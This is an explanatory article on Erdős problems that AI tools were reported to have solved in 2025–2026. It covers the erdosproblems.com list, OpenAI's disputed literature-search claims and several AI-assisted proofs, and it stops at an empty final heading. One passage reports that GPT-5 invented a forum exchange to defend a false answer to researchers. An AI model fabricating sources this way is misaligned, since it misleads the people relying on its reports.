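# Erdős problems reported as solved with AI help in 2025, and the disputes over them

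## What are the Erdős problems, and what does "open" mean on the website that lists them?

An Erdős problem is a mathematical question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. Most belong to number theory, the study of whole numbers, or to combinatorics and graph theory, which deal with finite arrangements and networks. In October 2025 staff at OpenAI said that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that a public website listed as open. Since then AI companies and hobbyists have used the site as an informal test of how well AI can do mathematics. To judge their results, readers need to know where the list came from and how reliable its "open" label is.

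### Erdős and his questions

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems in many of them. He lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, and sent mathematicians around the world more questions by letter. He often promised to pay the first solver out of his own pocket. He offered $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands for a few that he thought important or difficult. The Combinatorics Foundation now pays these prizes once a reputable journal has published the solution.

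Problem #143, for example, carries a $500 prize and concerns infinite sets of real numbers greater than 1, spaced so that no whole-number multiple of one element comes closer than 1 to another element. Erdős asked whether such a set must be sparse in two senses. The first is that the sum of 1/(x log x) over the whole set is finite, and the second is that the sum of 1/x over the elements below n grows more slowly than log n. For sets of whole numbers, the spacing condition means that no element divides another, and Erdős proved in 1935 that the first sum is then finite. For real numbers, Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman settled the question about 1/x in 2025. The Erdős Problems website still listed #143 as "open" that December because the question about 1/(x log x) remained unsolved.

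### The website

Partial collections already existed, such as UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, which has 170 entries. But nobody had put the whole range in one place until Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list in early 2023. Bloom found it hard to keep track of which problems had solutions, and wanted the list mainly for his own use. He put a couple of hundred problems online at erdosproblems.com, using ChatGPT to write the code. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

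Bloom chooses which questions to list. He includes any question that appeared on one of Erdős's published problem lists or carried a cash prize. He usually leaves out remarks like "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. He also includes some questions that other people asked first and that Erdős liked and repeated.

The list has kept growing since it began. The counts below come from the forum post *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), the OpenAI-led paper *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Quanta Magazine, and *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems), a tracker of the site's data. Where a source gives only two of the three numbers, the third is calculated by subtraction.

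| Date | Listed | Solved | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | Bubeck and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

Between October 2025 and August 2026, the number of solved problems rose by about 145, but the number of open ones fell by only 33 because Bloom added 112 problems. The open count is therefore a poor gauge of progress. It also depends on which labels are counted as open. Of the 645 unresolved problems in October 2026, 593 were labelled simply "open", 25 "falsifiable" (a finite counterexample would refute them), 7 "verifiable" (a finite example would prove them) and 8 "decidable" (only a finite check remains). The other 12 had labels about whether the standard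 axioms of mathematics can prove or disprove them. The site colours only the open, falsifiable and verifiable problems as open, as Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out to fellow contributors in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*. By that rule, the October figure would be 625.

Problems were moving from open to solved well before the dispute, with 111 relabelled from January 2024 to August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some had been solved years earlier, and their labels changed only because somebody had rediscovered or verified an old proof. In August 2025, Bloom added comments to the problem pages at colleagues' suggestion. Professional mathematicians and others formed a community around them. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on #1102 in early November. Later that day Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known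 living mathematicians, objected to a step, and van Doorn persuaded him that it was valid.

### Why "open" is provisional

Bloom puts a disclaimer under each open problem, saying that the status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website" and that readers should search the literature before putting serious effort into the problem. He is blunter in the site's FAQ, where he writes, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". Bubeck and colleagues write that, in practice, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. By this definition, a problem can be listed as open even if no one has tried to solve it.

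Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University and one of Bubeck's co-authors, learned this from #490. As a graduate student, he spent some time on the problem and told other students at an informal meeting that it was beautiful. He eventually found a 1976 paper that had solved it, titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". Erdős posed so many problems that such a title does little to narrow a search. The site's numbers don't help either, because Bloom assigned them himself and no older paper uses them.

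A 1984 paper contains the answer to Problem #515 but mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Let f be an entire function, meaning a function of a complex variable that is smooth over the whole plane, and suppose f is not a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is a path running out to infinity along which the integral of |f| to the power −λ is finite for every positive λ. The paper deals with integrals of e to the power −F, where F belongs to a wide class called the subharmonic functions. The logarithm of |f| is subharmonic, and |f| to the power −λ equals e to the power −λ log |f|, so Erdős's integral is a special case. Someone who searched for the integral as Erdős wrote it would probably never find the paper.

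Other solutions are easy to miss because of where they were published. Christian Pommerenke solved #1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, relying mainly on work in an earlier paper in German. The published review of the 1961 paper did not mention the comment. Feng and colleagues note that an example Marshall Hall gave in passing in 1947 disproves #707, which Erdős conjectured decades later.

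### Easy, hard and misstated problems

Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", Tao said, according to an article in The Decoder on one of the AI solutions. Many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. If an AI solves a problem that had been open for fifty years, Tao thinks the most likely explanation is that hardly anyone had tried to solve it.

The hardest Erdős problems include questions that have shaped whole fields. The unit distance problem (#90), from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508), which Erdős adopted from others, is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), from September 2026, still gave the answer as 5, 6 or 7. Bloom had by then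 criticised the use of his full list as a measure of AI, because it mixes such questions with ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. Many of the problems that AI solved were forgotten ones, and were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. In August 2026 Bloom selected the 68 problems he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were open. He says the choice is personal, but it suggests that roughly one in ten of the open problems would be a major result if solved.

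Prizes help a little in telling the two apart. Bloom considers them a reasonable guide to what Erdős found interesting or hard, though he cautions that Erdős was not always consistent about the amounts. Some of the 68 have no prize.

A problem can also be misstated, meaning that the listed wording is not the question Erdős had in mind. Often the error makes the problem trivial. Sometimes Erdős himself was responsible. In #872, two players take turns choosing whole numbers from 2 to n, and no chosen number may divide another. One player wants a long game and the other a short one, and the question is how long the player who wants a long game can make it last. Erdős did not specify who moves first, which may change the answer. He stated #75, a question about infinite graphs, correctly in two papers and wrongly in a third, and the site accurately copied the wrong version. Bloom sometimes rewords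 problems to make them clearer, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed their meaning.

A single word can make a problem ambiguous. Part of #741 depends on the meaning of "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set takes up, which has several technical definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third. In October 2026, the site's data listed 11 problems as ambiguous, which can only include the cases somebody has noticed.

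### What "AI helped solve it" can mean

People have used the phrase for at least five different things.

Literature identification means using an AI tool to find a published solution to a problem that the site lists as open. It adds no new theorem, though it may take some understanding. For part of #750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper that constructs graphs needing infinitely many colours, in which any m vertices include nearly m that can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Erdős had asked for one edge-free group of nearly m/2 vertices. The larger of the two groups is big enough, and GPT-5 made this easy step without prompting, according to Bubeck and colleagues. Scientific American reported that, by February 2026, most of the help AI had given with Erdős problems was literature search of this kind.

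In a rediscovery, the AI produces a proof and somebody later finds that a solution was already in print. It is then hard to know whether the model derived the proof or recalled it from training. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan faced this problem with a question about error-correcting codes that was not one of Erdős's. After several false arguments, GPT-5 gave them an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. Noga Alon of Princeton had posted a paper with exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When asked afresh, GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call the danger of reproducing a known proof in this way "subconscious plagiarism". They searched their own system's reasoning logs for signs of copying earlier solutions and found none, but they concede that the model could have learned a solution in training.

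An autonomous solution is a proof whose mathematical ideas came from the AI, with no significant human contribution. Most readers will assume this is what a headline means. Such a claim also requires the proof to be the first, which no literature search can establish beyond doubt, so Feng and colleagues describe their own classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty". An autonomous solution does not imply that the problem was difficult, since a model can also solve an easy problem alone.

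Human–AI collaboration, in which people and models both contribute ideas, covers a wide range of cases and is awkward to record. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a separate list of unsolved problems called *Open Problems*, used to credit a solution to AI only if the AI had worked entirely by itself, and credited all other solutions to humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for cases where people had directed the work but would probably not have succeeded without the model.

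Formalisation means rewriting a statement or proof in a language that a computer can check, usually Lean. An AI may do this for a proof that mathematicians have known for decades. In October 2026 Willems counted 318 Erdős problems with a solution in Lean. Five of them were still marked unresolved, because a Lean solution can enter the data before a person has reviewed it.

### What a Lean check establishes

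In Lean, one writes both the statement and the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and no referee has to read the argument to be sure of it. Lean could have bugs, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the risk of a false proof being accepted as exceedingly small. A submission might also redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or assume what it should prove. Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against this with a program that compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement and rejects any extra axiom.

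Someone still has to write the trusted copy of the formal statement, and a valid proof will pass the machine check even if that statement misstates the problem. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked a forum of Lean users whether a new machine-checked proof was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

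The lack of a Lean proof also doesn't show that a solution is wrong, because a correct proof can be very laborious to put into Lean. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Lean also can't show whether a result is new. It would accept a correct formal proof of #490 whether or not the 1976 paper existed. Feng and colleagues, who had to vet a large batch of AI answers by hand, found it harder to determine whether a solution was already in the literature than to check that it was correct.

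## What did OpenAI claim in October 2025, and what had GPT-5 found?

The dispute began with a successful literature search. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the Erdős Problems website and noticed that #339 looked too straightforward to still be open. He told Scientific American, for *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that he had usually found solutions to such problems after enough searching on Google. This time he gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and its first answer pointed him to a published proof. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and the two tried the rest of the list.

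### The posts

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the #339 result on X on 12 October. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" the problem, in quotation marks, by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. On 17 October Sellke reported that the larger search with GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had "all been open for decades".

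Sellke's wording was accurate. "Found solutions" is ambiguous, since one can find a solution by looking it up or by working it out, but careful readers could tell from "listed as open" that he meant the website's label. Weil's "previously unsolved" was false because it described the problems themselves, which had already been solved, rather than their status on the website. "Open for decades" was also wrong. #1043 dates from 1958 and was solved by 1961. #339 was open for more than two decades, but it was solved in 2003.

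Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, he explained, and he personally had not known of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

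Bubeck also deleted a post, his second announcement, which he had made on the Friday and about 100,000 people had seen. He took it down the next day, saying that people had misunderstood him, but left up his post of 12 October. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Erdosgate* that he knew nobody who believed this explanation. Bubeck later posted a longer one, conceding that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that his joke about #339 had been the wrong tone for the moment. He wrote that he was excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge. His first post supports this, because it said outright that the solution was 20 years old, but people who saw only the later posts had no indication of that.

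### How the search worked

Sawhney and Sellke described their method in November 2025, in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution, or for partial progress worth mentioning on the site, despite the "open" label. The prompt contained no hints about the particular problem. They ran some queries in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and others through OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them query many problems at once and use GPT-5 again to filter the answers. According to Sellke's post, they ran thousands of queries in total.

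The ten problems were #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #903, #1043, #1079 and the second of #883's two parts. The search found full solutions to about one in seventy of the roughly 700 problems open on the site at the time.

Sellke's post counted eleven cases of partial progress. The paper lists ten (#32, #167, #188, #750, #788, #811, #827, #829, #1011 and #1017) and treats the eleventh, #1041, as the correction of a misprint in the problem's statement. For #827, Erdős's original paper contained an error, which Martínez and Roldán-Pensado later explained and repaired. None of these findings was new mathematics, although the paper separately reports a new result on #848, to which GPT-5 contributed an idea.

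Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to check by hand. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overrated the partial progress it had found. They did not say how many of its suggestions they rejected. The same paper describes a separate case in which GPT-5 did invent a source. While defending a false answer to the question about error-correcting codes, it told Guruswami and Gopalan that one of them had asked the question on an internet forum and received that answer, though no such exchange had taken place.

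### What GPT-5 had to find

Problem #339 is about sets of whole numbers called bases. A set is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r of its elements. The square numbers, for example, are a basis of order 4. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different elements must make up a positive share of all whole numbers. They posed the question alongside many others in a 100-page paper from 1980. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, so finding the one that answers the question by following citations would take a person a very long time. People on the site's forum had discussed #339 without finding the answer.

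The answer is yes. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved it in 2003 in *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, and Bloom now credits them on the page for *Problem #339*. This was probably one of the easier finds, because the title includes Erdős's name and "restricted addition", the specialists' term for adding distinct elements. Somebody who knew the term could plausibly have found the paper with an ordinary search.

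That is much less likely for #515, the question about integrals answered by a more general 1984 theorem on subharmonic functions. Before accepting this answer, Sawhney and Sellke also had to check that the theorem's definition of "subharmonic" allows functions to take the value minus infinity. The theorem covers Erdős's question only if it does, because log |f| is minus infinity wherever the function f equals zero. GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that made the definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

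For #1043, take a polynomial f whose leading coefficient is 1, and mark every point z of the complex plane at which |f(z)| is at most 1. If f(z) = z, the marked region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether every such region has a shadow of length at most 2 on at least one line. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no, with a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. (He also proved that some line always has a shadow shorter than 3.30.)

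The side remark in Pommerenke's 1961 paper applies a theorem from that paper to a figure he calls the "5-Stern", or five-pointed star, and refers the reader to his German paper of 1959 for the details. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival in this field, also credits Pommerenke with the answer in *Erdős Problem 1043*, its version of the problem written in Lean.

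For #750, one of the partial results, the 1982 paper does not state the result in the form Erdős wanted. GPT-5 had to add the step of taking the larger of two edge-free groups. A mathematician would see this step at once, but a keyword search could not have supplied it.

### Search or discovery?

Critics mainly complained that OpenAI had presented a search as a discovery. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* took "found solutions" to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems, as most readers would. A friend of Marcus compared the claim to telling your girlfriend you "figured out" a problem when you just googled it. The Decoder asked why Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had contributed, would choose such an ambiguous phrase, and why leading researchers would share dramatic claims without checking them.

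The complaint about the posts is hard to rebut, but some critics extended it to the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". In these ten cases, however, GPT-5 credited other people by giving references to their papers, and Weil's post left those people out.

Others consider this kind of search difficult and valuable in itself. A mathematician looking for a result usually follows long chains of references or tries to guess another author's phrasing. Bubeck and colleagues write that with GPT-5, one can simply enter the statement. They argue that finding the papers for #515, #750 and #1043 required the model to read them in detail and apply "a genuine understanding of mathematics".

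Most of the paper's authors had an interest in saying so, and Sawhney later took leave from Columbia to join OpenAI. But Bloom had no such interest, and even in his complaint he called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call the models "just a search engine", because once or twice one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Terence Tao thought AI's most immediate value lay in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with people still checking the results. OpenAI later reported him as saying that AI had given his papers more comprehensive references, but that the models were useful assistants and not yet peers.

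The examples show that GPT-5 could match a question to an answer in a different vocabulary, and sometimes in a different language, and could then help an expert confirm the match. No ordinary search engine did that, though "understanding" is a strong word for it. The ten successes don't show how reliably GPT-5 did it, because they don't include the solutions it missed.

### The solutions it missed

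The best-documented miss is #707, for which Erdős offered $1,000. He conjectured that any finite set of whole numbers with no repeated difference can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some number v. This is a set of remainders modulo v in which every nonzero remainder occurs exactly once as a difference between two elements. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7, because its six differences modulo 7 are the numbers 1 to 6 in some order. Erdős repeated the conjecture in at least 16 papers published from 1976 to 1997.

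Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved the conjecture with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While preparing their paper, they came across Hall's 1947 counterexample, {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}. They had already done what they considered a reasonably deep literature search, and found Hall's paper by accident when reading about a different conjecture. They report that no large language model could find the result, even when told firmly that it existed.

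Hall's example follows quickly from his theorems. Suppose B is a perfect difference set, with each remainder as a point and each shifted copy of B as a line, and call a point x marked if 2x is in B. If B has an even number of elements, no line contains more than two marked points. If B has an odd number, all the marked points lie on one line. Now suppose B contains Hall's five numbers. Then −4, −3, 0 and 2 are all marked, and shifting B down by 4 gives a line containing −4, −3 and 0, so B can't have an even number of elements. If B has an odd number, that line must also contain 2, so 6 is in B. But then the difference 6 occurs twice, as 6 − 0 and as 0 − (−6).

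Alexeev and Mixon suggest several reasons why the models failed. Hall mentioned the example in passing after a theorem, and had no reason to flag it because Erdős didn't pose the problem until three decades later. No later author seemed to have made the connection. Richard Guy's standard book on unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before presenting the conjecture as open. The text may also have been behind a paywall. Alexeev and Mixon could find a passage from the paper's first page through Google, but not passages from later pages. This evidence is indirect because it concerns Google's index, not the models' training data.

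The oversight was so strange that they wondered whether Hall's proof had a flaw. They spent about a month having ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both counterexamples, which came to more than 6,000 lines. ChatGPT had been unable to find Hall's paper, but it could help verify the result once somebody had shown it the paper.

AI models can sometimes find even obscure remarks. GPT-5 found Pommerenke's, and Google's Gemini later found that a remark deep in a 1981 paper solves #1089. The site already had 1,103 problems by 20 October, so #1089 was probably on the list that Sawhney and Sellke had searched, which suggests that GPT-5 missed the 1981 remark.

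### What a failed search is worth

Partly because of their work, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting on the site when GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. A report takes little effort to produce, anyone can add to it, and it gives "open" a firmer basis than before, when the label might rest on one person's search.

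A failed search is stronger evidence that a problem has no published solution than its listing as open, but how much stronger depends on what share of existing solutions a search would find, which nobody has measured. Suppose 5% of the problems listed as open have a solution in print, and a search finds half of these. A failed search then lowers the chance that a problem has a published solution from 5% to about 2.6%. Further searches may lower it less than one would expect, because the same paywall can keep every model from reading a paper.

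In December 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for Erdős problem #333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto announced that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and no human had solved before. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the question himself in a 1977 paper. The October search had covered every problem then listed as open, but #333 was still listed as open afterward. Barreto admitted the mistake and wrote that this was the second time it had happened to him and that it was "quite gut-wrenching". He asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

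## Which AI solutions of late 2025 were new, and how many were there?

In late 2025, AI tools contributed to new proofs of Erdős problems, but none fully solved a previously unsolved problem on its own. The first result that mathematicians widely accepted as such a solution came on 6 January 2026, for #728. Some of the earlier cases were collaborations, one solved an easier version of the question, and others turned out to be solutions that had already been published.

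### #848: an idea from GPT-5 inside a human proof

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. Problem #848, which Erdős published in 1992, concerns sets of numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is never squarefree for any members a and b, including when a = b. One such set consists of the numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on). The product of any two of them leaves remainder 24, so adding 1 gives a multiple of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225 = 9 × 25. Erdős asked whether any such set could be larger than this one when N is large.

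The remainder-7 set contains 4% of all numbers, so a proof has to show that no other set can exceed 4%. Wouter van Doorn had already proved a weaker limit in the comments on the problem's page. If a = b, then a² + 1 must be a multiple of p² for some prime p, which is possible only for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13, 17 and so on). This limits any set to about 10.5% of all numbers.

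Sawhney then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by Stijn Cambie, another contributor to the site. After 21 minutes the model produced the idea of using a single member b of the set to restrict all the others. Suppose b leaves a remainder other than 7 or 18 when divided by 25 (numbers with remainder 18 work as well as those with remainder 7). Then for any other member a, the numbers a² + 1 and ab + 1 can't both be multiples of 25, so at least one must be a multiple of another prime's square, which happens less often. The limit falls to about 5.5%.

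GPT-5 made numerous errors in trying to extend the idea, but the idea was sound, and Sawhney quickly turned it into a complete proof. If b is even, for instance, then ab + 1 is odd and can't be a multiple of 4, which lowers the limit to 3.8%. That is below 4%, so a set containing such a b can't be as large as the remainder-7 set. Similar casework rules out odd values of b. The result was new, but GPT-5 did not produce it autonomously. Bubeck and colleagues credit van Doorn, Cambie and a third commenter, Weisenberg, and describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". They also link to the transcript, so readers can check who contributed what.

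### #124: the easier of two questions

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, had proved #124 "all by itself". The problem starts from a few whole-number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, add up to at least 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large number is a sum with one term for each base, where each term is written in its base using only the digits 0 and 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 23 is 12 + 4 + 7, since 12 is 110 in base 3, 4 is 10 in base 4 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

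This question has a very short answer. A number with digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d. One can list the powers of all the bases in increasing order, which for bases 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If no power exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every whole number is a sum of listed powers, each used at most once. For any power x on the list, the powers of d that come before it add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, the earlier powers total at least x − 1, so x exceeds that total by at most 1.

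The argument depends on the 1s at the start of the list. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors asked a harder question that leaves out 1 and possibly other small powers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states the two versions separately in Lean and credits the easier one to the mathematician Boris Alexeev "using Aristotle".

The same day, in the discussion Nguyễn had started, Thomas Bloom accepted the proof as a correct answer to a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but put it at the level of a mathematical competition. He would not have been surprised if the problem had appeared in one, in which case the solution could have been in Aristotle's training data. Erdős had posed the easier version on its own in two fairly obscure collections from 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder one and miswritten it. As weak evidence against this, Bloom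 noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. He hadn't tried it himself before adding it to the site. By 2 December Aristotle had also solved #481. Bloom called both problems "definitely on the easy end" and expected that AI would, for now, contribute nothing new on almost all the others.

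### #1026 and #333: proofs already in print

Problem #1026 is about lists of different positive numbers. The problem is to find the largest share of a list's total that one can always collect by picking terms that, in their original order, only rise or only fall. For a list of k² numbers, that share is 1/k, so one can always collect at least half the total from four numbers.

One proof uses squares. For each number x in the list, draw a square with sides of length x. Place its top right corner at the point whose horizontal coordinate is the largest total of any rising selection ending at x, and whose vertical coordinate is the largest total of any falling selection ending there. No two squares overlap, because a later number extends either the rising or the falling selections that end at an earlier one. All the squares fit inside a big square with side S, where S is the largest total of any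 rising or falling selection, so their areas add up to at most S². If the k² numbers have total T, the areas add up to at least T²/k², so S is at least T/k.

In December 2025 Alexeev used Aristotle to prove this case in Lean. Contributors to the forum then worked with AI tools to find the answer for lists of other lengths. A day later somebody found a 2016 paper that had already proved the case of k² numbers. The public community wiki where Terence Tao recorded AI contributions to Erdős problems therefore lists #1026 twice, once among AI proofs with an earlier published counterpart and once among collaborations between people and AI.

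The Christmas proof of #333 was also a rediscovery. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". In January 2026, Bloom's suspicion about competition problems proved right in another case, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of #397. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), that problem was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

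### AlphaEvolve's constructions

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects and doesn't write proofs. A language model rewrites the search programs, a scoring program measures the best object each one finds, and the better programs go into the next round. The method suits questions about how good a construction can be, and it usually improves a bound without settling the problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems, some of them Erdős's. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Problem #36 is about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal halves so that no single difference between members of the two halves occurs too often. In the best split, the most common difference occurs about cn times, and earlier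 work had placed c between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper figure to 0.380924. It also improved constructions for variants of #507, which is about placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, and of #1097, which is about differences in arithmetic progressions. In January 2026 *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lowered the upper figure for #36 again, to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Even a simple baseline that kept the best of 25,600 attempts beat AlphaEvolve.

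### #728: the first widely accepted autonomous solution

Problem #728 is about how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. As Erdős worded it, the question has trivial answers. If a = n, both products equal n! × b!, so the condition holds for every b, and a + b can exceed n by any amount. Contributors to the website therefore had to work out what he meant, and they settled on a version in which a and b must both stay well below n and a + b should exceed n by an amount comparable to log n.

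*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), by a software engineer who is one of the forum's most active contributors, records what happened next. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one reading of the problem, but the forum decided that this was not the intended reading and counted the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the intended version. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof from the new argument on 6 January. This proof shows that for any constants C₁ < C₂, the excess lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n in infinitely many examples.

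The method starts by choosing n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition then becomes that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k must divide the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Both numbers are binomial coefficients.

One can check this separately for each prime p. By Kummer's classical theorem, the exponent of p in the prime factorization of the second number equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, with m = 3 and p = 2, the binary sum 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, and the number of ways to choose 3 objects from 6 is 20, which is divisible by 2² but not 2³. It is enough to find an m for which, for every prime p, the number of carries is at least the exponent of p in each of m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k.

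For primes above 2k this always holds. For smaller primes, the proof considers every m from some large M to 2M. In a typical m, between a third and a half of the digits in base p are large enough to force a carry, so there are many carries. But a high power of p rarely divides any of only k consecutive numbers. After the exceptions for all the small primes are removed, some values of m remain, and any of these gives an example. Tao noticed that the margin is wide enough for the same argument to work for k far larger than log n.

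The solution to #728 counts as autonomous by the usual test, which is whether the mathematical ideas came from the AI. People chose the problem, settled its wording and passed one system's output to the other. For a time, some contributors believed that the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it didn't, and Tao vouched for the result's autonomous status. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

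Novelty was harder to establish. KoishiChan, a contributor who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for #728. The closest work was a 2015 paper in which the number theorist Carl Pomerance proved, also by counting carries, that for any fixed k and almost all n, the number n + k divides the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. Unlike #728, his theorem keeps k fixed and concerns one factor at a time. When forum members asked him about the new proof, Pomerance replied on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument. He soon wrote a note that did so, with slightly stronger conclusions than the first version of the AI argument. Tao pointed out that the AI solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the problem's original wording had been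 faulty.

Problem #728 was new, but a specialist who had read Pomerance's paper and knew the corrected question could plausibly have solved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists it among problems that were "open but minor" and were solved with known methods. That seems a fair description of the mathematics, but for judging AI, it matters more that two publicly available systems went from a question to a checked proof without anyone supplying the ideas.

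### Counting the results

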